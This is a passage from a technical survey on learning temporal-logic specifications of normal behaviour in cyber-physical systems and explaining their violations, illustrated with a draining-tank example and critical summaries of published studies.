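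An online version of the method learns from one recording at a time. It keeps a collection of candidate formulas and adjusts their numbers slightly after each mistake or narrow success. Using 2,000 recordings of the same kinds of voyage, it found a formula of the same form with an error rate of 8.85%. This took 11 minutes when the method didn't track its error rate as it learned.

| Part of the formula | Basic version | Online version |
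|---|---|---|
| Lower limit for y | 21.73 | 19.88 |
| Time window for y | 28 to 227 minutes | 174 to 228 minutes |
| Upper limit for x | 34.51 | 34.08 |
| Time window for x | 308 to 313 minutes | 92 to 297 minutes |

The two position limits moved by less than 20 metres, but the time windows changed almost completely. A coastguard officer could reasonably take the position limits seriously, but would be wrong to conclude from the time windows that anything in particular happens 28 minutes into a normal voyage.

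### Learning without labels

Most plants don't have labels for their recordings. Jones, Kong and Belta, in *Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, handled this in 2014 with two assumptions: attacks are rare, and recordings made during an attack look different from normal ones. Their program minimises

tightness penalty + (sum of shortfalls)/(νN) − ε

where N is the number of recordings and ν is the largest share of them that could be anomalous. A recording has a shortfall if its robustness is less than ε/2. The middle term discourages the program from calling many recordings anomalous, and does so more strongly when anomalies are expected to be rarer. Subtracting ε rewards a wide gap between the two groups. The tightness penalty stops the program from choosing a formula that every recording satisfies.

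Their penalty favours low upper limits, high lower limits and windows that start early, but it ignores when a window ends. In the pump-stop formula, it would therefore lower the 55 cm limit but not shorten T, which is the number the engineer wants.

In a simple test with 100 recordings, four of them attacks, the program found a formula that classified every recording correctly. On another 100 recordings, seven of them attacks, it missed one attack by a tiny robustness margin of 0.0018.

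The more realistic test was a simulated train with three braked cars. The brakes engage after the speed exceeds 28.5 metres per second and release after it drops below 20, so the speed of a healthy train goes up and down. An attacker can disable the brakes. From 43 normal recordings and 7 in which all three brakes were disabled, the program took 154 seconds to learn that a normal train has some moment in the first 100 seconds such that

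- its speed drops below 24.9 m/s at least once between 10 and 69 seconds later, and
- its speed exceeds 17.66 m/s at least once between 13.9 and 44.2 seconds later.

This formula made no mistakes on the 50 recordings used to learn it, but Jones and colleagues report no test on new ones. The second condition doesn't help identify the attacks, because a train that can't brake stays above 24.9 m/s and so always exceeds 17.66 m/s. That condition is part of the description of normal trains, but an engineer who wants to know why a train was flagged needs only the first.

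### Other ways to search

The simplest alternative is a template, where an engineer writes the structure of the formula and a program fills in the numbers. The resulting formula describes something the engineer already cares about, but it can't reveal a pattern that nobody thought of.

If there is a simulator, the program can also use it to test the limits it has found. Bartocci and colleagues describe a loop in which one program proposes numbers that fit the recordings so far, and another searches for a simulated run that violates the formula with those numbers. For the tank, the first might propose T = 29, and the second might find a run in which a healthy tank takes 33 seconds. That run is added to the recordings and the loop repeats. The loop ends when the search finds no more counterexamples, which is weaker evidence than a solver's proof that none exist.

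Decision trees combine short formulas into a larger one. At each branch, the program chooses the short formula that best separates the remaining normal recordings from the anomalous ones, such as "the peak stays below 71 cm". It splits the recordings by whether they satisfy that formula, and repeats the process until each group is mostly normal or mostly anomalous. To turn the tree into a single formula, the program joins the conditions along each path to a "normal" leaf with "and", then joins the paths with "or". A tree with many branches can produce a very long formula and may fit chance patterns in the training recordings, so some versions prune the tree.

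Genetic programming starts with a population of random formulas. It combines parts of the better ones, makes random changes, and repeats this for many generations. It doesn't need a fixed form, so it can find formulas that nobody would have put in a template. However, two runs may give quite different results.

Gradient-based methods adjust all the numbers in small steps, as in training a neural network. This is difficult for choices such as "and" versus "or", which can't change gradually. *From High-Level Communication Requirements to KPIs via Conformal Signal Temporal Logic Learning* (Chen, Giustini and colleagues, 2026) replaces each such choice with a probability and pushes it towards 0 or 1 during training. A person still has to choose the number of layers and what each layer may contain.

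Chen and colleagues tested this on a simulated mobile game. They labelled a recording good if the delay stayed below 100 milliseconds throughout and the backlog of unsent data stayed below 30 kilobytes for the last five of 61 time steps. So unlike in most tests, the correct formula was known. One training run gave a formula with an accuracy of only 65%. Another run on the same data reached 96.9% with this one:

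- the delay is always below 137 milliseconds in steps 20 to 31, and
- the backlog is always below 55 kilobytes in steps 25 to 60.

The formula's delay limit is 37% too high, its backlog limit is nearly twice the true one, and both time windows are wrong. A network operator who used these numbers as service targets would be far too lenient. The formula still sorts the recordings almost perfectly, presumably because few games had a delay between 100 and 137 milliseconds without also having trouble in the middle of the recording.

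### Detecting failures early

A learned formula can also run as a monitor that raises the flag itself, and the choice of formula affects how early the warning comes. For the flagged tank, the time limit triggers an alarm 29 or 38 seconds after the pump stops, depending on T, but a peak limit of 71 cm triggers one while the pump is still running.

*Interpretable Early Failure Detection via Machine Learning and Trace Checking-based Monitoring* (Brunello, Geatti and colleagues, 2025) uses genetic programming to learn such monitors. Each formula describes a pattern in the past that should never occur. Once the pattern has occurred, nothing later can undo it, so the alarm is final. The paper proves that a monitor for these formulas only has to check the recording so far, which avoids building a separate machine whose size can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the formula. A graphics processor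 can check many formulas on many recordings at once.

The program learns formulas that separate the early, healthy part of a failing recording from its later part, and that healthy recordings don't come close to triggering. After each of several passes over the data, it cuts off every failing recording just before the formulas found so far would raise an alarm, so that the next pass has to learn formulas that detect earlier signs of the same failure.

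Brunello and colleagues compared this method with an earlier genetic method on data from data-centre hard drives, a simulated chemical plant and simulated jet engines. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, recall is the share of failures caught, and F1 combines the two.

| Data | Method | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard drives | earlier | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
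| Hard drives | new | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| Chemical plant | earlier | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Chemical plant | new | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Jet engines | earlier | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.77 |
| Jet engines | new | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.89 |

The only large improvement was on the jet engines, where roughly nine more of the 39 failures were caught, with two or three more false alarms among the 61 healthy engines. That is a good trade for an engine, though it might not be for a cheap pump. For the hard drives, both methods missed about half of the 86 failures.

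For the chemical plant, the program kept finding new formulas even though detection was already perfect, and it ended up with a large collection. Brunello and colleagues leave this for future work. One likely reason is that a fault in a plant with 52 measured variables disturbs many of them, so there are many ways to separate the recordings, just as the tank's recordings could be separated by draining time or peak level.

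### When a threshold isn't enough

An expert can sometimes see that a signal is wrong without being able to state a limit for it. *Formal Specifications with Data-Driven Signal Analysis* (Bloem, Maderbacher and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in voltage regulators, which keep an output voltage steady when the supply or the load changes. After each disturbance the voltage should settle, but sometimes it keeps oscillating slightly. These oscillations can stay within the specified limits and still shorten the circuit's life.

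The SIGMA system uses a specification to select the part of a recording to check and a learned model to classify it as normal or anomalous. The program finds each disturbance using a pattern written by an engineer. It then fits three straight lines to the voltage that follows and treats the third as the settled part. It measures features of this part, such as its slope and how much it oscillates at different frequencies, and passes them to an autoencoder or a one-class support vector machine trained only on normal examples.

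SIGMA was right for 87% to 90% of the settled parts on the regulator design it was trained on, depending on the model and features. For comparison, Bloem and colleagues used fixed thresholds on the average voltage, its range and its largest deviation from the target, measured over the last 30% of each interval. These thresholds found only 14 of 48 anomalies.

That comparison favours SIGMA somewhat. The two methods had different test sets, and the thresholds were midpoints between the normal and anomalous averages of features, none of which measured oscillation. Better features might have made thresholds more competitive. SIGMA's explanations are also incomplete, because an engineer learns which interval was abnormal and what the program measured there, but not why another detector made the final decision.

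### Accurate formulas that are false

When there are more than two kinds of recording, a program can learn one formula per kind and assign each new recording to the kind whose formula it violates least. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference with Many Classes* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that such a program can classify a recording correctly even when the recording violates the formula for its own kind, as long as it violates the others more.

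The evaluation measured accuracy and how often recordings satisfied the formula for their own class. For ships in a harbour scenario, accuracy was 98% and satisfaction was 92%. For a robot arm performing twelve tasks, accuracy was 90% but satisfaction was only 72%. In one task, rotating an object, the learned height limit was slightly outside the range of the recorded movements, so none of the test recordings satisfied the formula. The program still classified 71% of them correctly.

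A formula like that is useless as an explanation because it is false of the recordings it is supposed to describe. A program can easily check for this by evaluating the formula on each recording. Wang and colleagues also tried moving the thresholds closer to the data, so that recordings would satisfy the formulas by a smaller margin. This made the harbour formulas tighter but reduced satisfaction from 92% to 87%.

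### What conformal calibration guarantees

Conformal calibration can provide a guarantee about new recordings, which none of these error rates does. Suppose a sixth normal recording of the tank comes from the same conditions as the first five. Each of the six is then equally likely to be the slowest, so the chance that the new one takes longer than 29 seconds is at most one in six. This guarantee for T = 29 holds for any distribution of draining times, but it is not very useful.

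In general, with n normal recordings and an acceptable false-alarm rate α, the limit is the k-th shortest time, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

For α = 10% and five recordings, k is 6, which exceeds the number of recordings, so no finite limit has this guarantee. Nine recordings are enough for 10%, and 99 are enough for 1%. The calculation requires the old and new recordings to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A drain that slowly clogs breaks this condition. The guarantee covers only false alarms, because the calculation uses no faulty recordings.

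Chen and colleagues apply a related idea to whole formulas. Their program runs a learning method up to ten times and keeps the formulas that are simple enough and different enough from those already kept. It calibrates both cutoffs on 120 pairs of training and validation datasets from similar tasks. If the calibration succeeds, there is a chosen probability that the resulting set contains at least one formula that meets a target accuracy, such as 80%.

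The guarantee applies to the set of formulas and doesn't identify the accurate one. The program then picks the formula that agrees best with the others in the worst case. In tests on a real 5G network, the chosen formula was about 87% accurate, compared with 66% for a single training run, but the guarantee doesn't cover those results. An accurate formula can also have the wrong limits, as the one with the 137-millisecond limit did. An engineer with one tank is also unlikely to have 120 datasets from similar tanks.

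Wang and colleagues instead calibrate a list of the kinds a recording might belong to. The list is guaranteed to include the true kind with a probability of, say, 90%, but this doesn't guarantee that the recording satisfies the formula for that kind.

They also compare calibrating all recordings together with calibrating each kind separately. Calibrating them together guarantees only that the list includes the true kind 90% of the time on average across all kinds, so good results for common kinds can hide poor results for a rare one. In a synthetic test with seven kinds, the list included the true kind for only 46% of the recordings of one kind. Separate calibration raised this to 87%. It can still fall short of 90% in a particular test because the guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets. Faults are usually much rarer than normal operation, so a plant would want separate calibration,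 but this requires enough examples of each fault, which few plants have.

### What the methods take for granted

All the methods that learn from labels need accurate labels. If someone labels a recording normal even though the tank took 50 seconds to drain because an inlet valve was left open, no single time limit T can separate the normal recordings from the flagged one, in which the tank took 47 seconds. A program that is allowed to lengthen the formula will probably find a complicated one that fits the wrong label.

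Labels can also be set by convention. For the jet engines, Brunello and colleagues treated the first 70% of each training engine's life as healthy, so an alarm at 69% counted as false even if the engine was already wearing out. If the labels are a detector's flags, the formula separates the recordings the detector flagged from those it didn't, including any it got wrong. The formula may still use different readings from those the detector used.

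The formula language must also be able to express the difference between normal and flagged recordings. Kong and colleagues' formulas compare one variable at a time with a fixed number. In the sealed tank, a faulty gauge might show a pressure that is normal for a different level, so each reading is within its usual range but the combination is wrong. Detecting this requires a formula that relates the two readings. Brunello and colleagues allow such comparisons, but adding them slightly reduced performance on the jet engines because the program had many more formulas to search. Time limits also depend on correct timestamps, because formal reasoning is only correct relative to its input. Heinzl and Nissl (2026) make this point about intrusion detection in *SoK*.

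Finally, the normal recordings have to represent normal operation, including conditions that haven't occurred yet. Bloem and colleagues tested this by applying SIGMA, trained on a simulated 5-volt regulator, to other designs without retraining. On a 3.3-volt design, the best version was right 77% of the time. On a 1.5-volt design, no version did better than 46%, mostly because the versions flagged normal behaviour as anomalous. On a more detailed simulation of a 3.3-volt circuit, accuracy ranged from 11% to 45%. In that test, 58 of the 64 settled parts were normal, so a program that never raised a flag would have been right 91% of the time. Bloem and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold with a few normal recordings from each new design.

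## Which moments in a recording break the specification?

Once a plant has a formula for normal behaviour, a program can check every new recording against it. The check only gives "satisfied" or "violated", so an engineer still has to find where the violation occurred among the 3,600 readings that a sensor taking one reading per second produces each hour.

For the tank, take the pump-stop rule with its middle limit of 38 seconds:

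whenever the pump stops, the level falls below 55 cm at some moment in the next 38 seconds

The flagged tank took 47 seconds, so its recording violates the rule. Its robustness of −4.5 does little to locate the violation, because that value comes from second 38 alone, when the tank came closest to satisfying the rule. At every earlier moment the level was even further above the limit.

### Temporal implicants

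Ferrère, Maler and Ničković studied this problem in *Trace Diagnostics Using Temporal Implicants* (2015). In ordinary logic, an implicant is a partial list of facts that settles whether a formula is true. A temporal implicant is a list of facts about particular moments that settles whether a recording satisfies a formula, regardless of what happened at other moments. It is like a sufficient explanation, except it may contain unnecessary facts.

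A program can find an implicant for a violation by working through the formula from the outermost operator inwards:

| Violated formula | Facts that account for the violation |
|---|---|
| A and B | those that violate A, or those that violate B |
| A or B | those that violate A, together with those that violate B |
| always A | those that violate A at one moment |
| eventually A | those that violate A at every moment in the window |

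"Whenever the pump stops" is an "always", so the program picks one pump stop after which the level didn't fall in time. The rest of the rule is an "eventually", so the program needs the level at every moment in the window. With one reading per second from second 0 to second 38, the implicant consists of the pump stop and 39 level readings. On a chart, the engineer would see the first 38 seconds after the pump stops highlighted.

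For "and" and "always", the program can choose which failure to report. If the tank drained too slowly after three pump stops, any one of them is enough to explain the violation, so the engineer may see only one.

Choosing separately for each part of a formula can also add unnecessary facts. Suppose the requirement is "the pump is off and the drain is open, or the pump is off and the alarm is silent". At some moment the pump is on, the drain is closed and the alarm is silent. The program might select the closed drain as the reason the first half failed. The second half failed only because the pump was on, so the implicant contains both facts, although the running pump was enough to make both halves fail. Fionda, Ielo and Ricca (2026), in *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces*, point out this weakness in the 2015 method, which computes a single implicant that may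 not be minimal.

### Locking and unlocking events

Fionda and colleagues treat a recording as a finite series of steps. At each step, every event on a list either happens or doesn't. A program can lock some of these facts as recorded and leave the rest free to change. Locking the facts in a sufficient explanation makes the violation unavoidable, while unlocking the facts in a contrastive explanation makes it possible to satisfy the formula.

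These are the same two kinds of explanation as for the tank's three readings, with facts about moments in place of readings. The paper proves that the definitions agree exactly, so hitting-set duality also applies here.

Their example is a delivery robot with two rules. Every request must eventually lead to a delivery, and whenever the battery is low, the robot must be charging at the very next step. Here is a recording that violates both rules:

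| Step | Request | Delivery | Battery low | Charging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | no | no |
| 2 | yes | no | yes | no |

The paper gives one explanation of each kind for this recording. Working through all eight facts gives three of each. The sufficient explanations are:

- the battery is low at step 2
- there is a request at step 2 and no delivery at step 2
- there is a request at step 1 and no delivery at either step

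The contrastive explanations all include the low battery, because no other change can repair the charging rule:

- remove the low battery and add a delivery at step 2
- remove the low battery and the request at step 2, and add a delivery at step 1
- remove the low battery and both requests

A low battery at step 2 is enough for a violation because the recording ends there, before the robot could have started charging. A robot that was just about to dock would also violate the rule. A weaker version of "next", which is automatically true at the last step of a recording, avoids this problem. The pump-stop rule has a similar problem if the recording ends ten seconds after the pump stops, since a healthy tank might not have drained by then. Someone has to decide whether such a recording counts as a violation, and the explanation depends on that decision.

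### The pump-stop rule and the impossible dip

If the pump stops only once, the tank's recording has exactly one sufficient explanation, the 40 facts in the implicant. These facts are that the pump stopped and that the level was at or above 55 cm at each of the next 39 readings. If any of them is missing, the recording might have satisfied the rule.

By duality, each of the 40 facts is then a contrastive explanation by itself. Changing one of them removes the pump stop, so the rule no longer applies. Changing any of the others puts the level below 55 cm at a single moment. For example, a level of 54 cm at second 20 would satisfy the rule. The actual level was about 69 cm, so the water would have to drop 15 cm in one second and come back up in the next. This is logically the smallest possible change, but it is physically impossible in a tank.

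A physical limit on how fast the level can change helps with both kinds of explanation. Suppose the limit is 1 cm per second. The level was 80 cm when the pump stopped, so it couldn't have fallen below 55 cm in the first 25 seconds. It was about 63.5 cm at second 30, so it couldn't have been below 55 cm at any time from second 22 to second 38. The pump stop and these two readings are enough to guarantee the violation, which reduces the explanation from 40 facts to three. The limit also rules out the one-second dip as a contrastive explanation, because even at second 38, where the smallest dip would be enough, the level would have to fall by more than 5 cm in a second. Any permitted change has to lower several consecutive readings, as faster draining would.

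To use such a limit, the solver has to reason about the actual levels. The facts in Fionda and colleagues' method record only whether something happened, so a fact like "the level is below 55 cm" doesn't include how far below it is.

### What "cause" means here

In *Causal Detection in Linear Temporal Counterexamples*, Meng and Alrajeh (2025) define the cause of a violation using the philosophical idea of an intervention. A cause is a set of facts in the recording. Reversing all of them would make the recording satisfy the formula, but reversing only some of them would not. Fionda and colleagues prove that these causes are the same as the contrastive explanations.

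So the tank's recording has 40 causes in this sense, and 39 of them are each the water level at a single second. These causes explain the verdict but not why the water was high. An engineer who reads "cause: level at second 20" as a diagnosis will look for an event at second 20, though nothing in particular happened then.

### Tests on event logs

Fionda and colleagues tested their method on six real event logs. Five came from a 2020 process-mining competition and recorded steps in handling travel expenses. The sixth followed patients with sepsis through a hospital. A program learned rules from each log, typically of the form "whenever one event happens, another follows", and combined them into a single formula. They then looked for all the explanations of each distinct recording, whether it violated the formula or satisfied it, allowing 10 seconds of processor time per recording.

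The program found every explanation for 1,053 of the 3,422 recordings, or 31%. The medians below cover only those recordings. An explanation's size is the number of facts in it.

| Event log | Recordings | All explanations found | Sufficient: median number | Sufficient: median size | Contrastive: median number | Contrastive: median size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic expense claims | 89 | 81 | 21 | 4 | 3 | 14 |
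| International expense claims | 733 | 181 | 83 | 6 | 38 | 14 |
| Travel permits | 1,478 | 312 | 177 | 6 | 51 | 20 |
| Prepaid travel costs | 198 | 180 | 43 | 4 | 4 | 18 |
| Payment requests | 80 | 79 | 12 | 4 | 2 | 16 |
| Sepsis patients | 844 | 220 | 24 | 6 | 50 | 12 |

The program took an average of 0.09 seconds to find a single sufficient explanation and about a second to find a single contrastive one, although for 155 recordings it found no contrastive explanation within the time limit.

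A clerk could easily read a sufficient explanation with four to six facts, but a typical travel permit has 177 such explanations. Contrastive explanations are longer, changing about 20 facts each, probably because many recordings break several rules. One broken rule guarantees a violation, but satisfying the formula requires repairing every broken rule.

An artificial test shows this with N rules, each requiring one event to be followed by another, and a recording that breaks all of them. There are N sufficient explanations with two facts each. A contrastive explanation has to fix every violation by either removing the first event or adding the second, so there are 2ᴺ of them with N facts each. Meng and Alrajeh's program, which tries larger and larger sets of changes, ran out of time beyond N = 4 even when it had to find only one. The new program listed all 4,096 for N = 12.

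### Proofs that an engineer can click through

A list of facts leaves the engineer to work out why together they violate the specification. *WHYMON*, by Lima, Huerta y Munive and Traytel, describes a monitoring program that also shows the reasoning. WhyMon reads events as they arrive, checks them against a formula, and builds a proof of each verdict. For every operator in the formula, the proof records which verdicts on its parts justify the verdict on the whole.

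The engineer sees the proof as a table. Each row is a moment in the recording, each column is a part of the formula, and each cell holds a verdict. Clicking a verdict highlights the cells that justify it. For the pump-stop rule, clicking the violated "eventually" would highlight the rows for the 38 seconds after the pump stopped, with "below 55 cm" false in each.

WhyMon's formulas can also refer to data, such as "some user logs in from two countries". There are infinitely many possible users, but most never appear in the log, and those users all share the same proof. WhyMon therefore sorts all possible values into a finite number of groups, with one proof for each group. A separate checker, which the researchers proved correct with the proof assistant Isabelle, can confirm that a proof justifies its verdict.

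Lima and colleagues tested WhyMon on stolen accounts. Online services often use statistics or machine learning to score the risk of a login, and it can take a long time to find out whether a score was right. The test used a synthetic dataset modelled on 31.3 million login attempts at a Norwegian telecommunications company. Most of the attacks were login attempts from an unusual address, so the researchers wrote a rule that matches when a user logs in from a new country within about two and a half minutes of an attempt from another country, with no attempts in between.

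In a stretch of 150 moments, the rule matched a known takeover. An analyst can click through the table to see that user 5 made an attempt from Norway, then no attempts, and then one from Romania less than 2.6 minutes later. This example shows what a proof looks like for one takeover that the researchers had already picked out, and it doesn't measure how often the rule would be right.

The proofs helped find mistakes in the rule. An earlier version included the condition that every login attempt by the user came from a given country. This condition is automatically true when the user makes no attempts, and the table showed it holding at moments where the researchers had expected it to fail. They had meant that the user had made no attempts since leaving the country, so they rewrote the rule. The checker would also have accepted proofs for the old version, because it checks only that a verdict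 follows from the formula.

The table also showed user 2, who accounted for about 45% of all entries in the dataset, repeatedly changing countries. Lima and colleagues suspect either an error in generating the data or a legitimate administrator's account, so these matches may well be false alarms even though their proofs are correct.

WhyMon is slow. Its table performs poorly on complicated formulas when a recording has more than 500 moments, and the faster command-line version took 48 minutes to process 51 minutes of logins. The researchers suggest finding violations with a faster monitor and using WhyMon only on the relevant parts of the recording.

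### Sorting violations into kinds

If hundreds of recordings violate a formula, many will be near-copies of each other, and an engineer would rather see one example of each kind than click through a proof for every recording. *Counterexample Classification* (Vick, Kang and Tripakis, 2021) proposed sorting violations by kind for models with discrete states, and tested the idea on a well-known security protocol. *Counterexample Classification against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) extends it to recordings of continuous measurements.

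Their program builds the classes from the parts of the formula. For example, if a car must always keep its speed below 90 and its engine below 4,000 revolutions per minute, one class contains the recordings that break the speed limit and another contains those that break the engine limit. A recording can belong to both.

The program can also divide the time window into k segments and use different parts of the formula in each, so it can distinguish recordings by the order of events. It leaves the boundaries between segments as parameters in a parametric STL formula. A recording belongs to a class if it violates that class's formula for some choice of boundaries, and an optimisation program searches for such a choice.

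The number of classes grows quickly with k. A window with two comparisons gives 4 classes for k = 1, 16 for k = 2 and 256 for k = 4. Many classes contain others, so the program arranges them in chains from narrow to wide and tests the middle class of a chain first. If the recording belongs to that class, it also belongs to all the wider ones in the chain, and if it doesn't, it can't belong to any of the narrower ones, so either result saves many searches.

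If the optimisation program finds suitable boundaries, the recording certainly belongs to the class. But the program searches only some of the infinitely many possibilities, so it can miss suitable boundaries and wrongly reject the class. The shortcut can then rule out narrower classes without checking them.

Zhang and colleagues tested the program on simulations of an automatic transmission and an engine's fuel control. For each of four formulas, they ran random inputs until they had 30 violations. With the two limits above and k = 4, checking every class took more than 10,000 seconds and the shortcut took less than 2,000. For two of the other formulas, only the shortcut finished in the time allowed.

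Of the 30 recordings that broke at least one of the two limits, 2 broke only the speed limit and 6 broke only the engine limit, so the other 22 must have broken both. For the fuel control, 11 recordings belonged to the class in which the air-fuel mixture is first too far above its target and later too far below, but not to the class with the opposite order. No recording belonged only to the opposite-order class. An engineer could use these counts to decide what to investigate first.

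However, the classes come from the formula and may not match the faults. No one compared them with known defects in the simulated systems. The method does not help with the pump-stop rule, because the rule's condition on the level contains only one comparison. A clogged drain and a pump that ran too long end up in the same class, however finely the program divides the 38 seconds. Adding a peak limit of 71 cm to the rule would separate them. A tank that starts at 60 cm and drains slowly would then break only the time limit, while the flagged tank, which peaked at 80 cm, would break both limits.

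### Counterexamples from a model checker

Researchers at the University of Molise in Italy use model checking to classify medical scans. *On the Adoption of Counterexample for Classification Task Explainability* (Mercaldo and Santone, 2024) proposes explaining such classifications with the counterexample that a model checker automatically produces when a formula fails.

First, a program has to turn a patient's scan into a model. *An approach leveraging radiomics and model checking for the automatic early diagnosis* (Varriano, Nardone and colleagues, 2024) describes how to do this for frozen shoulder. Software computes numerical features from each slice of the scan, such as how much the brightness varies. Another program replaces each number with "low", "medium" or "high". Each slice becomes one step in the model, so position in the body takes the place of time. In an example with 17 slices,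 the variance is high throughout, while a feature called energy is high in slices 1 and 2, medium in 3 and 4, low in 5 to 13, medium in 14, and high in 15 to 17.

The next step is to write a temporal-logic formula for the disease. Varriano and colleagues had radiologists pick out 6 patients with obvious signs of frozen shoulder from their 55, and based the formula on what those 6 had in common. In *On the Adoption of Radiomics and Formal Methods for COVID-19 Coronavirus Diagnosis*, a program generates the formula from two patients in the same category. The model checker then returns "true" if a patient's model satisfies the formula, which counts as a diagnosis, and "false" if not.

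Replacing numbers with a few levels loses detail that a formula may need. If the tank's levels range from 20 to 80 cm and the program divides them into three equal parts, "medium" covers 40 to 60 cm. No formula about that model can then refer to 55 cm, so none can state the pump-stop rule.

A model checker returns a counterexample only when a formula is false. Here, a true formula means that the patient has the disease, so there is no counterexample for the patients who most need an explanation. One solution is to check the opposite formula, which says that the disease pattern is absent, and use its counterexample as the reason.

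The form of the evidence depends on the logic. Rensink (2026) explains in *Visualising CTL Witnesses and Counterexamples* that for formulas about a single course of events, a counterexample is one sequence of states. But some logics can also express what might happen. In a board game, for example, we can ask whether the player could go on forever without winning while a win always remains possible. The evidence for "yes" must include both an endless loop and the ways out of it that lead to a win, so no single sequence is enough. Rensink works out the smallest such evidence for one of these logics, CTL, and how to draw it. The COVID-19 study used a more expressive relative of CTL, the mu-calculus.

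A patient's scan contains only one series of slices, so the counterexample to a formula about a single course of events is that series, or the part of it up to the point where the formula fails. For the flagged tank, the counterexample would be the recording the engineer already has. To turn the counterexample into an explanation, a program still has to find which facts in it matter, for example by locking and unlocking them.

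### A pilot study on liver scans

The same group applied the approach to a more difficult diagnosis. When colorectal cancer spreads to the liver, the first tumours are too small to show up on a scan. In *Early Diagnosis of Liver Metastases from Colorectal Cancer through CT Radiomics*, Rocca, Brunese and colleagues (2021) tried to detect them from features that radiologists can't see.

The researchers looked back at CT scans of 30 patients from one hospital. Nine had colorectal cancer and no visible liver tumours at the time of the scan, but developed them between four months and eight years later. The other 21 had been scanned for other reasons and had no sign of cancer or chronic illness. Doctors marked the liver by hand in about 70 slices per patient. A data-mining program then selected 22 features that best separated the two groups, and the researchers narrowed these down before the model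 checker classified each patient.

The formula was true for 7 of the 9 cancer patients and for none of the 21 others. That gives a precision of 100%, a recall of 78% and an accuracy of 93%. (The discussion mentions only one missed patient, whose tumours appeared after eight years, but the table of results has two, and so does the recall.)

With so few patients, these figures are very uncertain. A standard 95% confidence interval for the recall runs from 40% to 97%. Even if the formula wrongly flagged one healthy person in ten, it would have an 11% chance of raising no false alarms among 21 people.

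Rocca and colleagues' formula may fit the 30 people in their study better than it would fit anyone else. They argue that a small sample is enough because experts write the formulas, so the method has no training set. But they chose the features by comparing the two groups of patients, built the formulas from similarities between patients in the same state of health, and describe no separate patients for testing. *Radiomics and 256-slice-dual-energy CT in the automated diagnosis of mild acute pancreatitis* uses the same approach but handles this better, because its formula comes from 6 patients and the model checker tests it on the rest.

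All the scans came from one type of scanner with one set of settings, and the researchers say the method is reliable only for those. The model checker returned only "true" or "false", and the paper names the features but doesn't give the formula, so a doctor would learn that a patient had been flagged but not which slices or values were responsible.

The comparison group is an even bigger problem. All nine patients who later developed liver tumours had colorectal cancer, and two of them had already had liver surgery, while none of the other 21 patients had cancer. A formula that recognised only some effect of the cancer or its treatment on the liver could have produced the same results. To find out whether the formula detects early metastases, the researchers would need scans from patients with colorectal cancer who did not develop liver tumours.

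## Where in the system did the abnormal behaviour begin?

The violation of the pump-stop rule traces back to 38 seconds of level readings, but the level sensor and the drain may both be working properly. Suppose a float switch normally stops the pump when the water reaches 60 cm, but this time the switch stuck. The pump kept running until the level reached 80 cm, which is why the tank took so long to drain. The fault is in the switch, but the recording contains only the water level.

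Finding where the abnormal behaviour began requires information that neither the detector nor the rule provides. This information can come from signals recorded inside the system, a model of how its parts affect one another, or a list of possible faults.

### The largest deviation can be downstream

*Graph-Free Root Cause Analysis* (Pham, 2026) shows why the reading that deviates most can point to the wrong component. Suppose an online service calls a database nine times in a row for every request. The time per call normally has a standard deviation of about 5 milliseconds, and a fault adds 10 milliseconds to each call, so the database is 2 standard deviations slower than usual. The service is 90 milliseconds slower, but its standard deviation is only 15 milliseconds because independent fluctuations in the calls partly cancel out, so it is 6 standard deviations slower. With k calls, the healthy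 service looks √k times as abnormal as the faulty database.

Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, studied detectors for industrial plants that predict each sensor's next reading and raise a flag when the total error is too large. An earlier study had ranked the sensors by their errors and located eight of ten attacks on a water plant, from a dataset containing 32. Fung and colleagues tested this ranking on 156 manipulations from three datasets and found that it performed poorly. Methods such as SHAP did better, but only when their input coincided with the start of the anomaly. The detectors often raised the flag either immediately or long after the anomaly began, and the results calculated at those times were inaccurate.

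A model trained to recognise particular faults would avoid the search, but someone would have to list the expected faults and collect examples of each, which Fung and colleagues consider infeasible for large plants.

Pham's method needs much less. It separates internal measurements, such as a program's memory use, from external ones that other components can observe, such as its response time. A faulty component should deviate in both, while a component that is just waiting for it should deviate only in response time. The method adds each component's largest internal deviation to its largest external one and ranks the components by the total.

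On 735 failures injected into three online systems, the method ranked the faulty component first 68% of the time, averaged over 11 types of fault. The best of twelve other methods did so about 56% of the time. But in about a third of the cases, healthy components also showed internal deviations. For example, a burst of requests can raise a healthy component's processor use.

### Following a map of the plant

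*Data-Driven Diagnosis for Large Cyber-Physical-Systems with Minimal Prior Information* (Steude, Diedrich and colleagues, 2025) adds a map of which subsystems can disturb which others. The tank's map would have arrows from the float switch to the pump, from the pump to the level, and from the level to the pressure.

A neural network trained on normal data flags individual subsystems. A second program then scores each possible source by how many flagged subsystems it could have disturbed, how close they are to it, whether it is flagged itself, and how long a chain of flagged subsystems leads away from it. The program can select a subsystem that looks healthy as the source if that subsystem could have disturbed the flagged ones.

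The program's answers included the true source in 82 of 100 simulated trials with a correct map, and in 30 the true source was the only answer. In 10 trials, the neural network hadn't flagged the true source.

On recordings of 11 attacks on a water-treatment plant with six stages, the program's answer included an attacked stage in eight cases. In one of these, the detector flagged stages 1, 2 and 6, and the program correctly returned only stage 1. In another case, the attackers manipulated stages 3 and 4, but the detector flagged only stage 2, and the program returned only stage 2 as well. Eight correct answers is only two more than a program would get by always answering "stage 1", because six of the attacks involved that stage.

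### CPSDebug

A program with access to the signals inside a system can look for where they first became abnormal. *CPSDebug* (Bartocci, Manjunath and colleagues, 2021) does this for models in Simulink, software in which engineers build simulations from connected blocks. It counts a run as failing if the run violates an STL requirement, and uses no trained detector.

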